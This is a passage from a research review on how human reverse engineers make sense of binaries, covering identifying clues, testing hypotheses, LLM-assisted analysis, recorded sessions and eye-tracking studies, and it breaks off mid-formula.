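Seven participants searched the web for constants or strings they thought were unique to one algorithm. One gave the example of MD5, a method of calculating a file's hash. MD5 starts from four fixed numbers, the first of which is 67452301 in hexadecimal. An analyst who finds this number in a binary can search for it online and identify the algorithm without tracing the calculation.

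Constants of this kind are good evidence because the program won't work correctly without them. A programmer can rename a variable or delete an error message without changing what the program does, but an MD5 function with different starting numbers would produce hashes that don't match anyone else's. To hide the numbers, a programmer has to do something like calculate them while the program runs.

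The starting numbers aren't quite enough to identify MD5, though, because MD4 starts from the same four and SHA-1 uses them along with a fifth. To tell the three apart, the analyst has to look for other constants, such as the table of 64 numbers that MD5 uses later in the calculation. After recognising the algorithm, the analyst still has to work out what it is for, since a program might use MD5 to check a download or to store a password.

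Other constants mean something only in context. One participant, reading a short function in a practice program based on a card game, saw it fill a list with the numbers 0 to 51 and thought of a deck of cards. He then saw the code set a variable named `hold` to the numbers 0 to 4, which made him think of poker. He stopped reading there and went back to the code that called the function. The same numbers would have been of little use to him in a program for printing invoices.

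### How clues disappear

Packing hides most clues. When researchers opened the Citadel malware in IDA Pro, they found only 13 functions, 11 imported library functions and 337 strings, according to *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet* (2014). Automatic unpacking tools didn't work because Citadel used its own packing method, so the team ran the file in a debugger until it had decompressed itself in memory. The unpacked program had roughly 800 functions, 386 imports and more than 900 decrypted strings.

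An analyst working from the packed file would mostly have been guessing about the code that unpacks it. But an experienced analyst can take the small number of library functions as a clue that the file is packed, because few large programs need only 11.

Compilers also hide clues without anyone intending it. According to *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (2021), a compiler may merge a library function's instructions into the code that calls it. The call disappears, and the function's instructions look like part of the program's own code. Disassemblers can match code against a database of known library functions, but merged code is harder to identify. Analysts who fail to recognise a library function can spend hours working out what its public documentation already explains.

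### How clues mislead

A false clue may do more harm than a missing one, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. *How Developers Choose Names* reports that Avidan and Feitelson showed misleading variable names to be worse than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters of the alphabet, because they can lead readers into errors.

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict what short Python or JavaScript functions would return for a given input, without running the code. Each student answered 12 questions. The researchers prepared five versions of every function, and no student saw the same function twice. For the misleading version, they replaced the names with plausible ones from unrelated code, so that a function for a number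 sequence became `smoothArea`.

| Version of the code | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.46% |
| Meaningless names | 1.78 points lower |
| Misleading names | 2.44 points lower |
| Altered control flow | 6.31 points lower |
| Altered control flow and meaningless names | 9.37 points lower |

Each version got about 120 answers, and the gap between misleading and meaningless names was less than one answer, so the experiment can't show which is worse. The original version was also harder to understand than ordinary code, because the researchers had replaced the function's name, which is often the most helpful clue, with `myFunct`.

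The task probably also understates the harm from false names, because the students had to trace the code to predict its output, whatever the names suggested. An analyst skimming a binary uses names to decide which functions to read, and might skip one whose false name makes it sound unimportant. The larger drop for altered control flow may matter more to binary analysts, since 13 of the 16 interviewed used the shape of the control flow as a clue. But the participants in this task were students reading source code, and trained analysts may cope better.

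### Professional hackers and protected code

Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017), in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, studied how professional security testers attacked protected software. Three companies in a European research project each protected an application with the project's tools, which obfuscated code, blocked debuggers and disguised data. The applications were a media player, a licence manager and a one-time password system, ranging from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of source code. The companies then asked teams of testers to defeat the protections, for example by forging a valid licence key. Each team worked full time for 30 days.

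The researchers couldn't watch the teams, who agreed only to write a report at the end. Seven researchers read the reports separately and attached 459 notes to passages about understanding the code. They then went through every note together in two long meetings and agreed on a model of how the testers worked.

Strings and library calls helped the testers even in protected programs. Testers used strings to narrow their search, because certain strings appear close to the code that handles the secret. They also watched the program's requests to the operating system, since some reading and writing of data happens near the secret. The testers learned more from libraries they recognised. In the password system, for example, a known data-storage library was a clue to what the program stored. Ceccato and colleagues concluded that developers should hide the libraries as well as their own code.

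The protections also produced clues. Testers learned to notice behaviour that made no sense for a media player, for example, because it might belong to a protection. Failures were useful too. When one team couldn't attach a debugger to the program, they guessed that the program had already attached one to itself to keep others out, since the operating system allows only one at a time.

An unexpected result can also come from the tool. One team saved a copy of a program's memory and found that part of it was missing. The researcher who annotated the passage noted that this made the team doubt the tool and change their strategy. An unknown protection could have caused the same gap, and a tester who guesses the wrong cause may spend days on the wrong problem.

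The study can't show how often clues misled the testers. No team attacked an unprotected version for comparison, and the companies didn't report what share of their time they spent on each activity, although the researchers had asked. The testers also knew the software was protected, so they were probably more suspicious of what they saw than an analyst of ordinary software would be.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks* (2018), Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues put eight small protected programs online and offered €200 to the first person to extract the secret key from each. The programs had 78 to 209 lines of source code, but the protected files held about 12 kilobytes to 5 megabytes of code. The tools had mixed the protections in with the original instructions, so attackers couldn't easily separate the two. One amateur broke five of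 the programs and described his methods by email. In one of the five, the researchers had translated the `main` function into instructions for an invented processor.

Nobody broke the other three programs, which all depended on a server. Two downloaded part of their code while running, and the third sent each character of the key to the server for checking. The five that the amateur broke contained everything he needed, though the researchers had disguised it. This suggests that missing code is a bigger obstacle than disguised code, but the evidence is thin. The amateur also reported trouble with a networking library, which he blamed on his own device, and that may be why he failed on the other three.

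## How do analysts test a guess, and what makes them drop it?

After an analyst uses a clue to guess what some code does, they can accept the guess, check it, or leave it and look elsewhere. *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations* (Bryant, 2012) describes this work as a cycle. The dissertation, written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, draws on interviews with experts and on sessions in which four other analysts worked on a practice program.

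### Bryant's cycle

In Bryant's model, an analyst sets a goal, plans how to reach it, carries out the plan, notices information, interprets it and adds it to what they know. The new knowledge leads to a hypothesis, which leads to a new goal, often to test the hypothesis.

The four analysts averaged a year and a half of experience in reverse engineering and about seven years in programming. Their program, Angler, accepts only the serial number that belongs to the user name entered, and they had to work out the rule connecting the two. Angler calculates four even numbers from the first four letters of the name, finds a pair of primes that add up to each one, and joins the primes with dashes. To someone who doesn't know this, the code looks like a long run of arbitrary checks on numbers. None of them finished in the time allowed.

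Bryant's Participant C, one of the two who got furthest, went through this cycle. C had found a call to a Windows function that fetches the text a user has typed into a box, but didn't know where the function put the text. After reading the documentation, C restarted the program and ran it just past the call to see whether the stack (an area of memory for a function's working data) now contained a pointer to some text. It did, and C guessed that this text was the serial number. That guess led C to the code that checks the serial number.

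The recordings support Bryant's list of steps better than their order. He split what Participants C and D said into 592 segments and labelled each with one of the seven steps. A second person labelled 173 of the segments, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). Bryant also counted how often each step followed each other step. After stating a hypothesis, D went straight on to a new goal 7 times out of 20, and C only 6 times out of 49. C went on to another hypothesis 19 times.

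Bryant ran a statistical test on the two sets of counts. The result was 202, above the threshold of 64, and Bryant took it as evidence that C and D shared a process. But this statistic gets larger the more two patterns differ, so a value that large would normally mean that C and D worked differently.

Participants A and B made less progress. A had no guess to test and at one point pasted a hash of the program's own file into the text box to see what would happen. Without a prediction, A could learn little from the program's response.

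B began well by looking for a stored password or serial number. When a likely address contained nothing useful, B correctly inferred that the program constructs the number instead of storing it. Later, B followed a series of calls out of the program and into a Windows library, apparently without noticing. A string there mentioned a folder of user settings, and B took this to mean that the program reads the serial number from a file in the user's profile. This fits poorly with B's earlier inference, but B spent most of the session on the library's text-handling code, even though the debugger was displaying the library's name.

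### Three guesses by experienced analysts

The interviews by Votipka and colleagues include a much cleaner test. A vulnerability hunter wanted to know whether some system software could be made to read memory that nothing had yet written to. Such memory contains whatever the computer last stored there, which may be secret. In outline, the code was:

```
main:
    reserve memory for x
    result = id_alloc(...)
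    if result is -1: exit
    read x
```

He hypothesized that `id_alloc` could finish without writing to `x`. For the flaw to be real, at least one path through `id_alloc` had to skip the write and return something other than -1, because a return value of -1 would make `main` exit before the read. He read the paths one at a time, from the bottom of the control-flow graph upwards, and left a path as soon as he saw a write to `x`. Two of the four paths wrote to `x` and the other two returned -1, so he dropped the hypothesis.

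He could refute the hypothesis completely because there were only four paths to check. Running the program would have been a worse way to refute it, since each run covers only one path. If the flaw had existed, though, a single run down the right path would have proved it.

The participant who took the numbers 0 to 51 for a deck of cards was much less thorough. The numbers could also have stood for the weeks of a year, or for the letters of the alphabet in upper and lower case. If the program was a card game, other signs of one should appear nearby, and the variable named `hold` was one, since it doesn't fit calendars or alphabets. He ran no further test. He needed only a rough idea of what the function was for, and if he was wrong, the code that called it would probably stop making sense.

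Another analyst suspected that some code was Blowfish, a published encryption algorithm, and compared its outputs with those of a reference implementation. If the guess is right, both must turn the same data and key into the same result. A match is very strong evidence for the guess, because Blowfish encrypts data in 8-byte blocks and an unrelated algorithm would produce the same block by luck about once in 18 billion billion tries. A mismatch is much weaker evidence against it, because the analyst may have the wrong key or the programmer may have altered the algorithm slightly. This test is therefore poor at refuting a guess, whereas the search through four paths could confirm or refute one.

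### What analysts do when they can't run the program

In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, a study at Sandia National Laboratories published in 2022, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad gave the same small program to 12 analysts, all from one large company and with at least two years' experience. The program controlled a device. According to its readme file, the device would unlock if the user's password allowed root (administrator) privileges or if the user had passed a password check recently enough. The analysts had up to two hours to work out whether anyone could get around these checks. They talked aloud as they worked and could read the code in IDA Pro and search the web, but could not run the program.

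Four of the 12 found the flaw, after 57 to 93 minutes. Starting the program with more than five arguments (extra words typed after its name) unlocked the device, whatever the password or the time.

Three researchers went through the recordings together and sorted the analysts' remarks and some of their actions into seven kinds:

| What the analyst was doing | Times |
|---|---|
| Gathering information, by reading code or looking things up | 574 |
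| Guessing what something does | 263 |
| Saying how they planned to answer a question | 253 |
| Renaming things or adding notes | 176 |
| Testing or assessing a guess | 145 |
| Saying what they wanted to know | 140 |
| Going back over what they had already found | 70 |

That is about 22 guesses and 12 tests per analyst. Some guesses evidently went untested, but the true gap is probably smaller. Testing a guess by reading more code looks much like gathering information, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues add that some mental work is hard to put into words. The rules also kept analysts from testing in their usual way. Eleven of the 12 said they would have run the program or used a debugger to answer certain questions.

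Participants often turned to documentation. Every participant looked up at least one library function, and 99 of the remarks concern information about functions. Looking up a function takes little effort and helps check a guess about a call, since the documentation lists the function's arguments and explains its return value.

The analysts moved between the seven activities in no common order. Nyre-Yu and colleagues argue that the three-phase model sums up progress towards a goal but leaves out how often analysts go back. The 12 analysts were much more alike in what they investigated. All of them tried to work out how the program used the time and how it checked passwords, and 10 looked at how it set privileges.

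The flaw had nothing to do with the password or the time, the two conditions in the readme. Eleven analysts went back to the readme during the session, and it may have kept some of them focused on those conditions. Focusing on them would be a reasonable way to start, but it would make an unlisted third way in hard to find. Nyre-Yu and colleagues don't report what the eight unsuccessful analysts believed when time ran out, so this is a guess.

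### Giving up without an answer

Analysts drop many guesses without finding out whether they were true. Participant C in Bryant's study wondered whether the picture in Angler's window was stored inside the program or in a separate file, searched for a while, found nothing useful and moved on. The answer would not have helped much with the serial number.

Participant D wanted to know which instructions changed a certain value in memory and considered three ways to find out. D chose to have the debugger pause the program at every write to that address, but so many instructions wrote to it that this took too long. D cleared the breakpoints and tried something else, though the question was still a good one.

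Bryant's experts said they decide whether to drop a line of inquiry by comparing their progress with what they would expect for the effort they have put in. One expert contrasted this with colleagues who "beat down a path until it's dead." The comparison matters most to people who hunt for vulnerabilities, because a program may not have any. The experts also spoke of a sixth sense for being on the wrong track, which they credited to experience. An analyst who has never taken apart a similar program doesn't know how fast the work should go, and so can't judge whether slow progress is a reason to stop.

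Analysts can also drop a guess when they find a more ordinary explanation. The experts said that beginners may not be able to tell code that is doing something tricky from code that the compiler has merely optimised. An experienced analyst who has seen the same optimisation many times can drop the suspicion at a glance.

Sometimes a program's behavior refutes a guess that the analyst hadn't put into words. An analyst who starts a program in a debugger may be assuming that it doesn't contain code to detect debuggers. If the program quits immediately, that assumption is probably wrong.

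Analysts need some sign that they know enough to stop. To find out whether a program sends data over a network, for example, an analyst can check every library call that could do this. If none of them does, the only remaining possibility is that the program loads the ability while it runs, an exception Bryant's experts mentioned themselves. Analysts should look harder for this exception when a wrong answer would do more harm.

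### Has anyone measured confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read ambiguous evidence as support. Reverse engineers seem prone to it because they work from partial clues and can spend days on one idea. One of Bryant's experts said an analyst can be led down a rabbit hole and waste a lot of time for nothing. Malware authors sometimes lay false trails, and an analyst who follows one thinks the work is going well.

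These are anecdotes. Bryant, Votipka and colleagues, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues did not measure the bias. The Sandia counts show how often analysts tested their guesses, but not whether they looked for evidence against them.

Participant B's mistake may have had a simpler cause than confirmation bias. B hadn't recognised that the code belonged to Windows, and someone who knew that would have had no reason to look there for a serial number. Holding on to a guess can also be reasonable, as Tiemens pointed out about programs that print their numbers in order.

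To separate bias from ignorance and from sensible persistence, researchers would need programs with a planted false clue, a record of what each analyst believed at each stage, and a way to tell whether the analyst's next step could have proved that belief wrong. They would also need a comparison group without the false clue, to show how many people reach the wrong answer anyway. Such experiments would be expensive, and researchers in this field rarely experiment on people. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21 of 571 papers on evaluating software protection include studies with human subjects.

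### When a language model makes the first guess

Analysts can now ask a large language model what a function does before they have read it. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested how this changes reverse engineering. They recruited 48 people, half of whom called themselves experts and half novices, and recorded 109 hours of their work. Each person worked on two programs of about 430 to 460 lines in IDA Pro, with a language model available for one of them, chosen at random. The model could summarise a function, identify a known algorithm, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or explain a library call, and participants could also chat with it freely. As in the Sandia study, nobody could run the programs.

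Each program contained a secret, and participants wrote an explanation of how to get it. Two researchers scored the explanations out of eight for understanding and agreed on 98% of the individual points. Each person's understanding rate was their score divided by the time they took.

Novices scored about 0.07 points a minute with the model, roughly double the 0.04 they scored without it. The difference between novices with the model and experts was no longer statistically significant, but with only 24 people in each group, a modest gap could easily remain. Experts gained almost nothing overall. With the model, they spent much less time on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms and much more on two that the programmers had designed themselves.

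The quality of the model's guesses varied in the same way. Basque and colleagues compared the names that people and models gave to functions with the real names. For well-known algorithms, the models were right 85% of the time and people 66%. For all other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be chance. A language model was presumably trained on many copies of a standard algorithm, so it identifies one much as an expert recognizes a familiar pattern. It is less helpful with new code, where an analyst most needs a good first hypothesis.

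Three participants came to believe in flaws that didn't exist. Each had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in the same program, and each reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) that the model had suggested. The overflows were supposedly in three different functions, so the mistakes didn't all come from one confusing piece of code. Each participant spent more than three times as long as average on the function concerned, so they evidently didn't accept the suggestion at a glance, but the extra reading didn't lead them to reject it.

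An analyst can run the vulnerability feature with one click, but refuting what it suggests can take a long time. To show that an overflow is impossible, the analyst has to rule out every path by which too much data could arrive, like the vulnerability hunter who checked four paths through `id_alloc`. A larger function may have far too many paths to check. With a debugger, the participants could have sent the program a long input and watched what happened. A harmless result wouldn't have proved the function safe, but it might have made them more doubtful of the suggested vulnerability.

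Others did reject bad suggestions. One expert wrote that the model had reported a use-after-free (a program using memory it has already freed) that wasn't there. Several participants called the vulnerability feature unreliable, and participants who used it more tended to score lower. The feature may not have caused the lower scores, because people who were stuck may have been more likely to use it.

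Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 explanations, 10 written with the model's help and 10 without. The only clear difference was that all three cases in which someone described a thing that didn't exist came from people using the model. The study counts only mistakes that remained in the final explanation, so its figures leave out any false suggestion that a participant believed for an hour and then dropped.

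People who did well tended to use the model early. Eleven participants asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, and nine of them were among the ten best performers with the model. The worst ten asked about twice as many questions per function as the best ten. Skilled analysts may need fewer visits, so copying their habit may not help a beginner. But the pattern fits Bryant's cycle, in which analysts use a first guess to decide what to check next. Understanding was also better among people who often asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves, but it had no clear link with the number of names the model inserted.

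The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these and probably report fewer flaws that don't exist, so analysts may get less practice at catching the false reports that remain.

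## What do recorded sessions show that interviews do not?

Recorded sessions capture habits that analysts may not notice, remember or think worth mentioning in an interview. For example, when someone reading a control-flow graph reaches a branch, they have to choose which of two basic blocks to read next. Mantovani and colleagues found that most people went to whichever block was closer on the screen. Experts did so in 87% of cases and novices in 88%.

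*Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of research on taking chips apart, makes the general case for log files and other records of behaviour. Unlike interviews, these records don't depend on people's memory or insight into their own thinking.

### Two small programs, one basic block at a time

Mantovani and colleagues presented their recordings at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. They had invited students from reverse engineering courses at three universities and members of nine top hacking-competition teams. Of the 95 people who responded, 72 finished both exercises, spending a total of 272 hours on them. The results cover only those 72, so they probably leave out some of the people who found the exercises hardest.

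In each exercise, participants had to describe the input that makes a stripped binary print "Success!!". One binary was a small server that adds one to a counter whenever another computer or program connects to it, and prints the message when the counter reaches three. The other takes a list of numbers and a letter. With `a` it adds the numbers up, with `r` it prints them in reverse, and with `s` it prints the message if the numbers are in order and there are at least four of them.

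The researchers also included functions that were irrelevant to the answer, three of the six in the server and five of the 14 in the list program.

Mantovani and colleagues used a web-based disassembler that kept only one block readable at a time. It recorded each action, with its time and place, whenever someone opened a function, moved to a block, followed a cross-reference or went back. The researchers discarded visits of less than half a second, because these were probably the mouse passing over a block on its way to another.

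### Fast analysts read less code, but that explains little of their speed

The researchers divided the 72 participants into 33 experts and 39 novices, partly by how quickly they had finished.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks that the median person never opened, out of 155 | 24 | 6 |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
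| Blocks visited once, for under two seconds | almost 22% | 7% |
| First visit to a block | 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Longest visit to a block | 6.8 seconds | 21.9 seconds |
| Share of time spent on useless functions, server | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Share of time spent on useless functions, list program | 8.3% | 8.6% |

An analyst can skip a block when an earlier one reveals its purpose. If a function begins by loading an error message, it probably handles errors, and an analyst who recognises this can leave without opening the rest. Experts evidently did this more often. Mantovani and colleagues also interpret very short single visits as people dismissing a block at a glance. In some of these visits, people may instead have understood the block at a glance, which would look the same in the log.

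Mantovani and colleagues' figures suggest that avoiding unimportant code accounts for only a small part of experts' speed advantage over novices. The study had started from the idea that this, rather than reading each block faster, was an expert's main skill. Novices spent only about a tenth of their time on the useless functions, and without that time they would still have taken more than three times as long as the experts. The useful functions also contained some irrelevant blocks, but these probably didn't take up enough time to explain the remaining difference.

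The researchers had expected experts to spend a smaller share of their time on useless functions than novices did, but the shares were almost equal. They suggest that novices were so slow on the difficult code that their time on useless code looked small in comparison. Novices took roughly three to six times as long as experts on every function in the list program. They took 4.8 times as long to work out that one function only checks whether the inputs are numbers, probably because experts have seen many such checks and recognise them.

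Most of the gap between experts and novices comes from code that everyone had to understand. Both groups made roughly 13 to 15 visits a minute, but experts needed far fewer visits. Novices kept returning to the same blocks and stayed longer when they did.

The length of a block had little to do with how long people spent on it. Mantovani and colleagues found 20 blocks that slowed down at least three novices but not the experts, and ten of these were only three instructions long. Some contained uncommon instructions, such as `sar`, which shifts a number's bits to the right. Others worked on data structures, so the reader had to track what was where in memory. Novices and experts both spent almost a fifth of their time on blocks that prepare arguments for a function call, probably because they were working out which values the function would receive.

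The logs also show the order in which people opened functions. Most went forward from `main`. Some worked backward, finding the call that prints the success message and following cross-references from there. Others went through the functions without regard to how they were connected, which Mantovani and colleagues call sequential exploration. The researchers found no significant difference in solution time between these strategies, or between people who followed each chain of calls to its end and people who looked at all of a function's calls before going deeper.

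Mantovani and colleagues' results for each participant are hard to reconcile with the first of these tests. The eight people who explored the list program sequentially each took more than seven hours over the two exercises, and none of the other 64 took that long. Mantovani and colleagues don't explain why their test missed this. Sequential exploration may have slowed these people down, or people who didn't know where to begin may have fallen back on it. The results for people who worked forward and people who worked backward show no such pattern.

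### Who counts as an expert?

Mantovani and colleagues classified participants using both self-reports and the time they took on the exercises, because they didn't want to rely on reputation or self-reports alone. Before the exercises, they asked each participant how often they reverse engineer binaries ("never", "sometimes", "often" or "usually"). The slowest participant who answered "often" or "usually" took 172 minutes. They counted everyone who took less time than this as an expert and everyone else as a novice.

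This definition is partly circular. The rule guaranteed that every expert was faster than every novice, so the average times of 92 and 340 minutes reflect the rule as much as the people. Mantovani and colleagues ran a statistical test on the two groups' times and took the result as a sign that the split was meaningful, but a split by time would pass such a test almost automatically. The rule also affects anything closely connected with speed, such as the number of visits. Someone who had never reverse engineered a binary would count as an expert if they were quick. The table therefore compares fast solvers with slow ones, who are not quite the same as experienced and inexperienced analysts.

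Some of the findings don't depend on the rule. People who said they "never" reverse engineer took 301 minutes on average, compared with 233 for "sometimes", 86 for "often" and 40 for "usually", though only three people answered "usually". Participants answered before they started, so this is good evidence that people who reverse engineer more often are faster.

The link between speed and skipping blocks also appears among the experts alone. The 12 who finished both programs in under an hour all left at least 23 blocks unopened. Of the other 21 experts, 13 left fewer than 23 unopened. This pattern can't show that skipping made people fast, because someone who understands the program sooner has less reason to open the remaining blocks.

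The similarities between the faster and slower groups are more trustworthy than the differences, because splitting people by speed exaggerates differences related to speed. Even so, both groups spent similar shares of their time on useless functions, made first visits of similar length and tended to choose the closer block.

In their study of language models, Basque and colleagues avoided the circularity by letting participants classify themselves and then measuring each participant's understanding rate separately. Doria and colleagues point out that this rate distinguished self-described experts from novices. Mantovani and colleagues acknowledge that a good analyst may be slow because they are careful, and suggest harder exercises for experts only, in which precision matters more.

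### Do analysts survey the program first?

Votipka and colleagues concluded from their interviews that analysts begin with an overview, but Mantovani and colleagues found little sign of one among their experts. Uwano and colleagues, whose result they used for comparison, had found that programmers reviewing source code went through 70% of it in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of Mantovani's experts did this, compared with 69.4% of the novices. The average expert had seen 48.2% of the blocks by the 30% mark. The five fastest experts on the list program opened new blocks at a fairly steady rate.

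These results may not conflict with the interviews, most obviously because the programs in the recorded sessions were small. The interview participants needed an overview to decide which parts of a program to read, but an analyst can simply start reading a program with six functions. Mantovani and colleagues suggest this explanation and expect analysts to survey larger programs more.

The blurred display prevented people from glancing over a whole graph, which may also have put them off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the novices used the same display and most of them saw 70% of the code early. But novices may not have known how much they could normally learn from a quick look, whereas experts may have decided an overview wasn't worth the effort in this tool.

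The percentages are also misleading because each person's 30% mark depends on their own total time. It came after about 28 minutes for the average expert and about 100 minutes for the average novice, so a novice who had seen most of the code by then may not have been surveying it. People who skip blocks also can't easily meet the 70% standard. The five fastest experts finished the list program having opened only 60% to 80% of its blocks, so to meet it they would have had to open nearly all of those blocks in the first 30% of the session. Mantovani and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting only the blocks that mattered, but even then the average expert had seen 53.4% of them at the 30% mark.

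Most importantly, the overview described in the interviews consisted mainly of listing strings and library calls, not reading code. Mantovani and colleagues had turned off the list of strings, but a panel beside the code listed all functions, including library functions. Participants could read the names there without moving the mouse over a block. Someone who saw `fork` and `accept` in the list could guess that the program was a server before reading any instructions, and the log would not record it. Participants also knew from the start that they were looking for whatever prints the success message, whereas analysts of real software often use the overview to find a target.

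The recordings are good evidence that fast analysts don't first read a small program from end to end, but weak evidence against the kind of overview that the interviews describe. They don't rule out a quick look at the code either, since the fastest participant on the server left `main` after a few minutes and came back only after looking over the rest of the program. To settle the question, researchers would need to record people working on large programs and log their use of lists as well as code.

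### Rewriting a program until it matches

Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022), in *Decomperson*, recorded the source code that people wrote as they tried to reconstruct a program. They ran a 24-hour online contest with 23 small binaries in five programming languages. The goal was perfect decompilation, which means writing source code that compiles to exactly the same machine instructions as the original. Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 managed this at least once. The researchers collected 35,530 submissions, including 329 perfect solutions.

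Contestants wrote code on the left of the screen, and the system compiled it and displayed the differences from the original on the right, usually within two seconds. Most of the score came from a measure called the Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the lines of machine instructions in the original and in the submission. The numerator is the number of lines they share, and the denominator is the number of lines that appear in either. If each has ten lines and they share eight, the similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. Contestants earned the rest of their score by passing hidden tests of the program's behaviour and by matching the original exactly.

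Burk and colleagues treat each submission as a hypothesis about how the programmer wrote a function, and the comparison as evidence for or against it. Suppose someone is reconstructing the PIN function from the start of this report and guesses that it rejects PINs of fewer than five characters. They submit `if (len < 5)` and see that the original compares the length with 3, while theirs compares it with 4. They change the 5 to a 4, and the lines match. The lines would also match if they had written `if (len <= 3)`.

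Contestants mostly tested small guesses. Between submissions, they changed about five lines and improved their similarity score by about 1.5% on average. An edit was almost as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and larger edits did little better than small ones. A small edit can change the score a lot, because changing the size of one variable can move everything else the function keeps in memory. Seeing which lines differed was probably more useful to contestants than the score.

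Burk and colleagues describe contestants working in two stages. They first wrote an outline of the whole program, with just enough of each function for the code to compile. Then they worked on one function until it matched or they got stuck, and moved on to another. Of the submissions that compiled and that the researchers could classify, 82% changed only one function, and people usually stayed with the same function in their next edit. The researchers see the outline as a counterpart to the overview and scanning that Votipka and colleagues describe, and the work on single functions as a counterpart to focused experimentation.

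The comparison is reasonable for the second stage but weak for the first. Contestants had to write an outline because incomplete code doesn't compile. They didn't have to decide where to look, since every function counted towards the score, and the binaries still contained function names. Not everyone wrote the outline first. On one of the C++ programs, a member of the winning team spent about ten minutes on `main` and outlined the other functions only when `main` needed them.

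People also differed in the order in which they took the functions. In programs with at least three functions, 46% of the perfect solutions dealt with `main` first and 29% left it until last. Beginners and experts did not differ significantly in this order, which agrees with Mantovani and colleagues' finding that the two groups used mostly similar strategies. Here, the researchers judged experience from a survey completed before the contest, not from speed. Beginners did fairly well on the programs written in C, but people with five or more years of experience had a clear advantage in the other languages.

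The unusual goal of perfect decompilation affects what the submissions show. On average, people had used about 70% of their time when their code first passed all the behavioural tests, and they spent the rest trying to get the compiler to produce identical instructions. This final stage took from 27% of the time for C++ to 51% for Rust. Many of the guesses made during it were about the compiler's quirks rather than what the program did. The log also omits whatever people worked out between submissions, often in other tools such as Ghidra.

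Contestants solved every program except one, which draws a fractal pattern in text characters. The two leading teams wrote versions that passed all the tests and matched at least 90% of the instructions. But the second-placed team wrongly believed the program did its calculation with ordinary decimal numbers, when the original used a built-in type for complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The tests couldn't reveal this mistake because both methods draw the same picture.

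### Finding candidates and checking them

In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues recorded eight students who had done well in a 14-week course, and one expert, as they worked on a chip design instead of a program. The participants had a list of the chip's 4,653 components and their connections, and they had to remove a watermark, a hidden signature a designer can use to prove that someone copied the chip. Fifty components looked as if they might belong to the watermark, and 30 did. The participants wrote short scripts to search and test the components, and the software logged every script and every component they selected.

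The researchers could therefore measure how long each student took to find the candidates and how long to check them. On average, the students spent 12% of their time finding the 50 candidates, 58% working out which 30 were real, and 30% removing the watermark.

This may not hold for other tasks. The students had a paper explaining how the watermark worked, so they knew what a candidate would look like. Someone without that knowledge would probably spend longer searching. Checking a candidate also meant writing a program to read its data, and the students must have spent some of the 58% getting that program to work.

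The paper's suggestion that people must go through the three phases in order is less informative than it seems. The researchers chose the phases in advance and defined when each was complete. Finding the candidates was complete when a script had accessed all 50, and checking them was complete when scripts had identified all 30 real ones and read their signatures. Nobody can read the signatures of components they haven't found, so these definitions almost guarantee the order. Even so, the logs show that the slowest student went back during the last phase to rewrite part of the search from the first.

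*The anatomy of hardware reverse engineering* reports a similar study of eight students and one expert, with an approach less open to this problem. The researchers developed their categories from the 2,445 log entries they examined.

The fastest and slowest of the eight students in the watermark study differed mainly in how long they stayed stuck. The fastest took 169 minutes, close to the expert's 162, and the slowest took 398. Programming skill doesn't explain the gap, since only 47% of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, against 73% of the slowest student's. Both had trouble reading data out of the candidates, which the fastest solved in about 10 minutes and the slowest in more than 70.

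The fastest student looked at several components by hand, divided the problem into parts, solved one with a script and adapted it for the others. He also planned ahead so that he could reuse much of his work when removing the watermark. The slowest student began checking candidates by running three scripts with no clear direction, and made progress only after inspecting some components by hand.

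## What have eye-tracking studies found?

Mantovani and colleagues' logs show which basic block a person uncovered, but not which instruction they looked at inside it. An eye tracker comes closer to showing this, because it records where the eyes come to rest. These pauses are called fixations, and people take in almost all visual information during them rather than during the quick jumps in between.

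*EyeLayer* (2026), a paper on using gaze data to improve automatic code summaries, attributes the assumption that a long fixation means mental effort to the psychologists Just and Carpenter. Even if the assumption holds, a long fixation on `cmp eax, 3` in the PIN function doesn't show what the reader concluded. One reader may decide that the function enforces a minimum length while another suspects that 3 is the number of attempts allowed, and their recordings could look the same.

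### Reading order

People read English text mostly from top to bottom, but programmers jump around in code. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (Peitek, Siegmund and Apel, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Busjahn and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 14 students on a beginners' Java course and six professionals. The students read code less linearly than English, and the professionals read code less linearly than the students.

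The comparison between students and professionals was weak because the two groups had only two pieces of code in common. The professionals generally had harder code, and they may have jumped around more while reading because that code was less linear. When Peachock and colleagues repeated the study with 33 students, they found no significant difference between beginners and more advanced students.

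Peitek and colleagues tried to settle the matter by giving the same ten short Java programs to 12 novices and 19 intermediate programmers. They also measured how far each program departs from running in the order in which it appears on the page:

i = Δ / Λ̄

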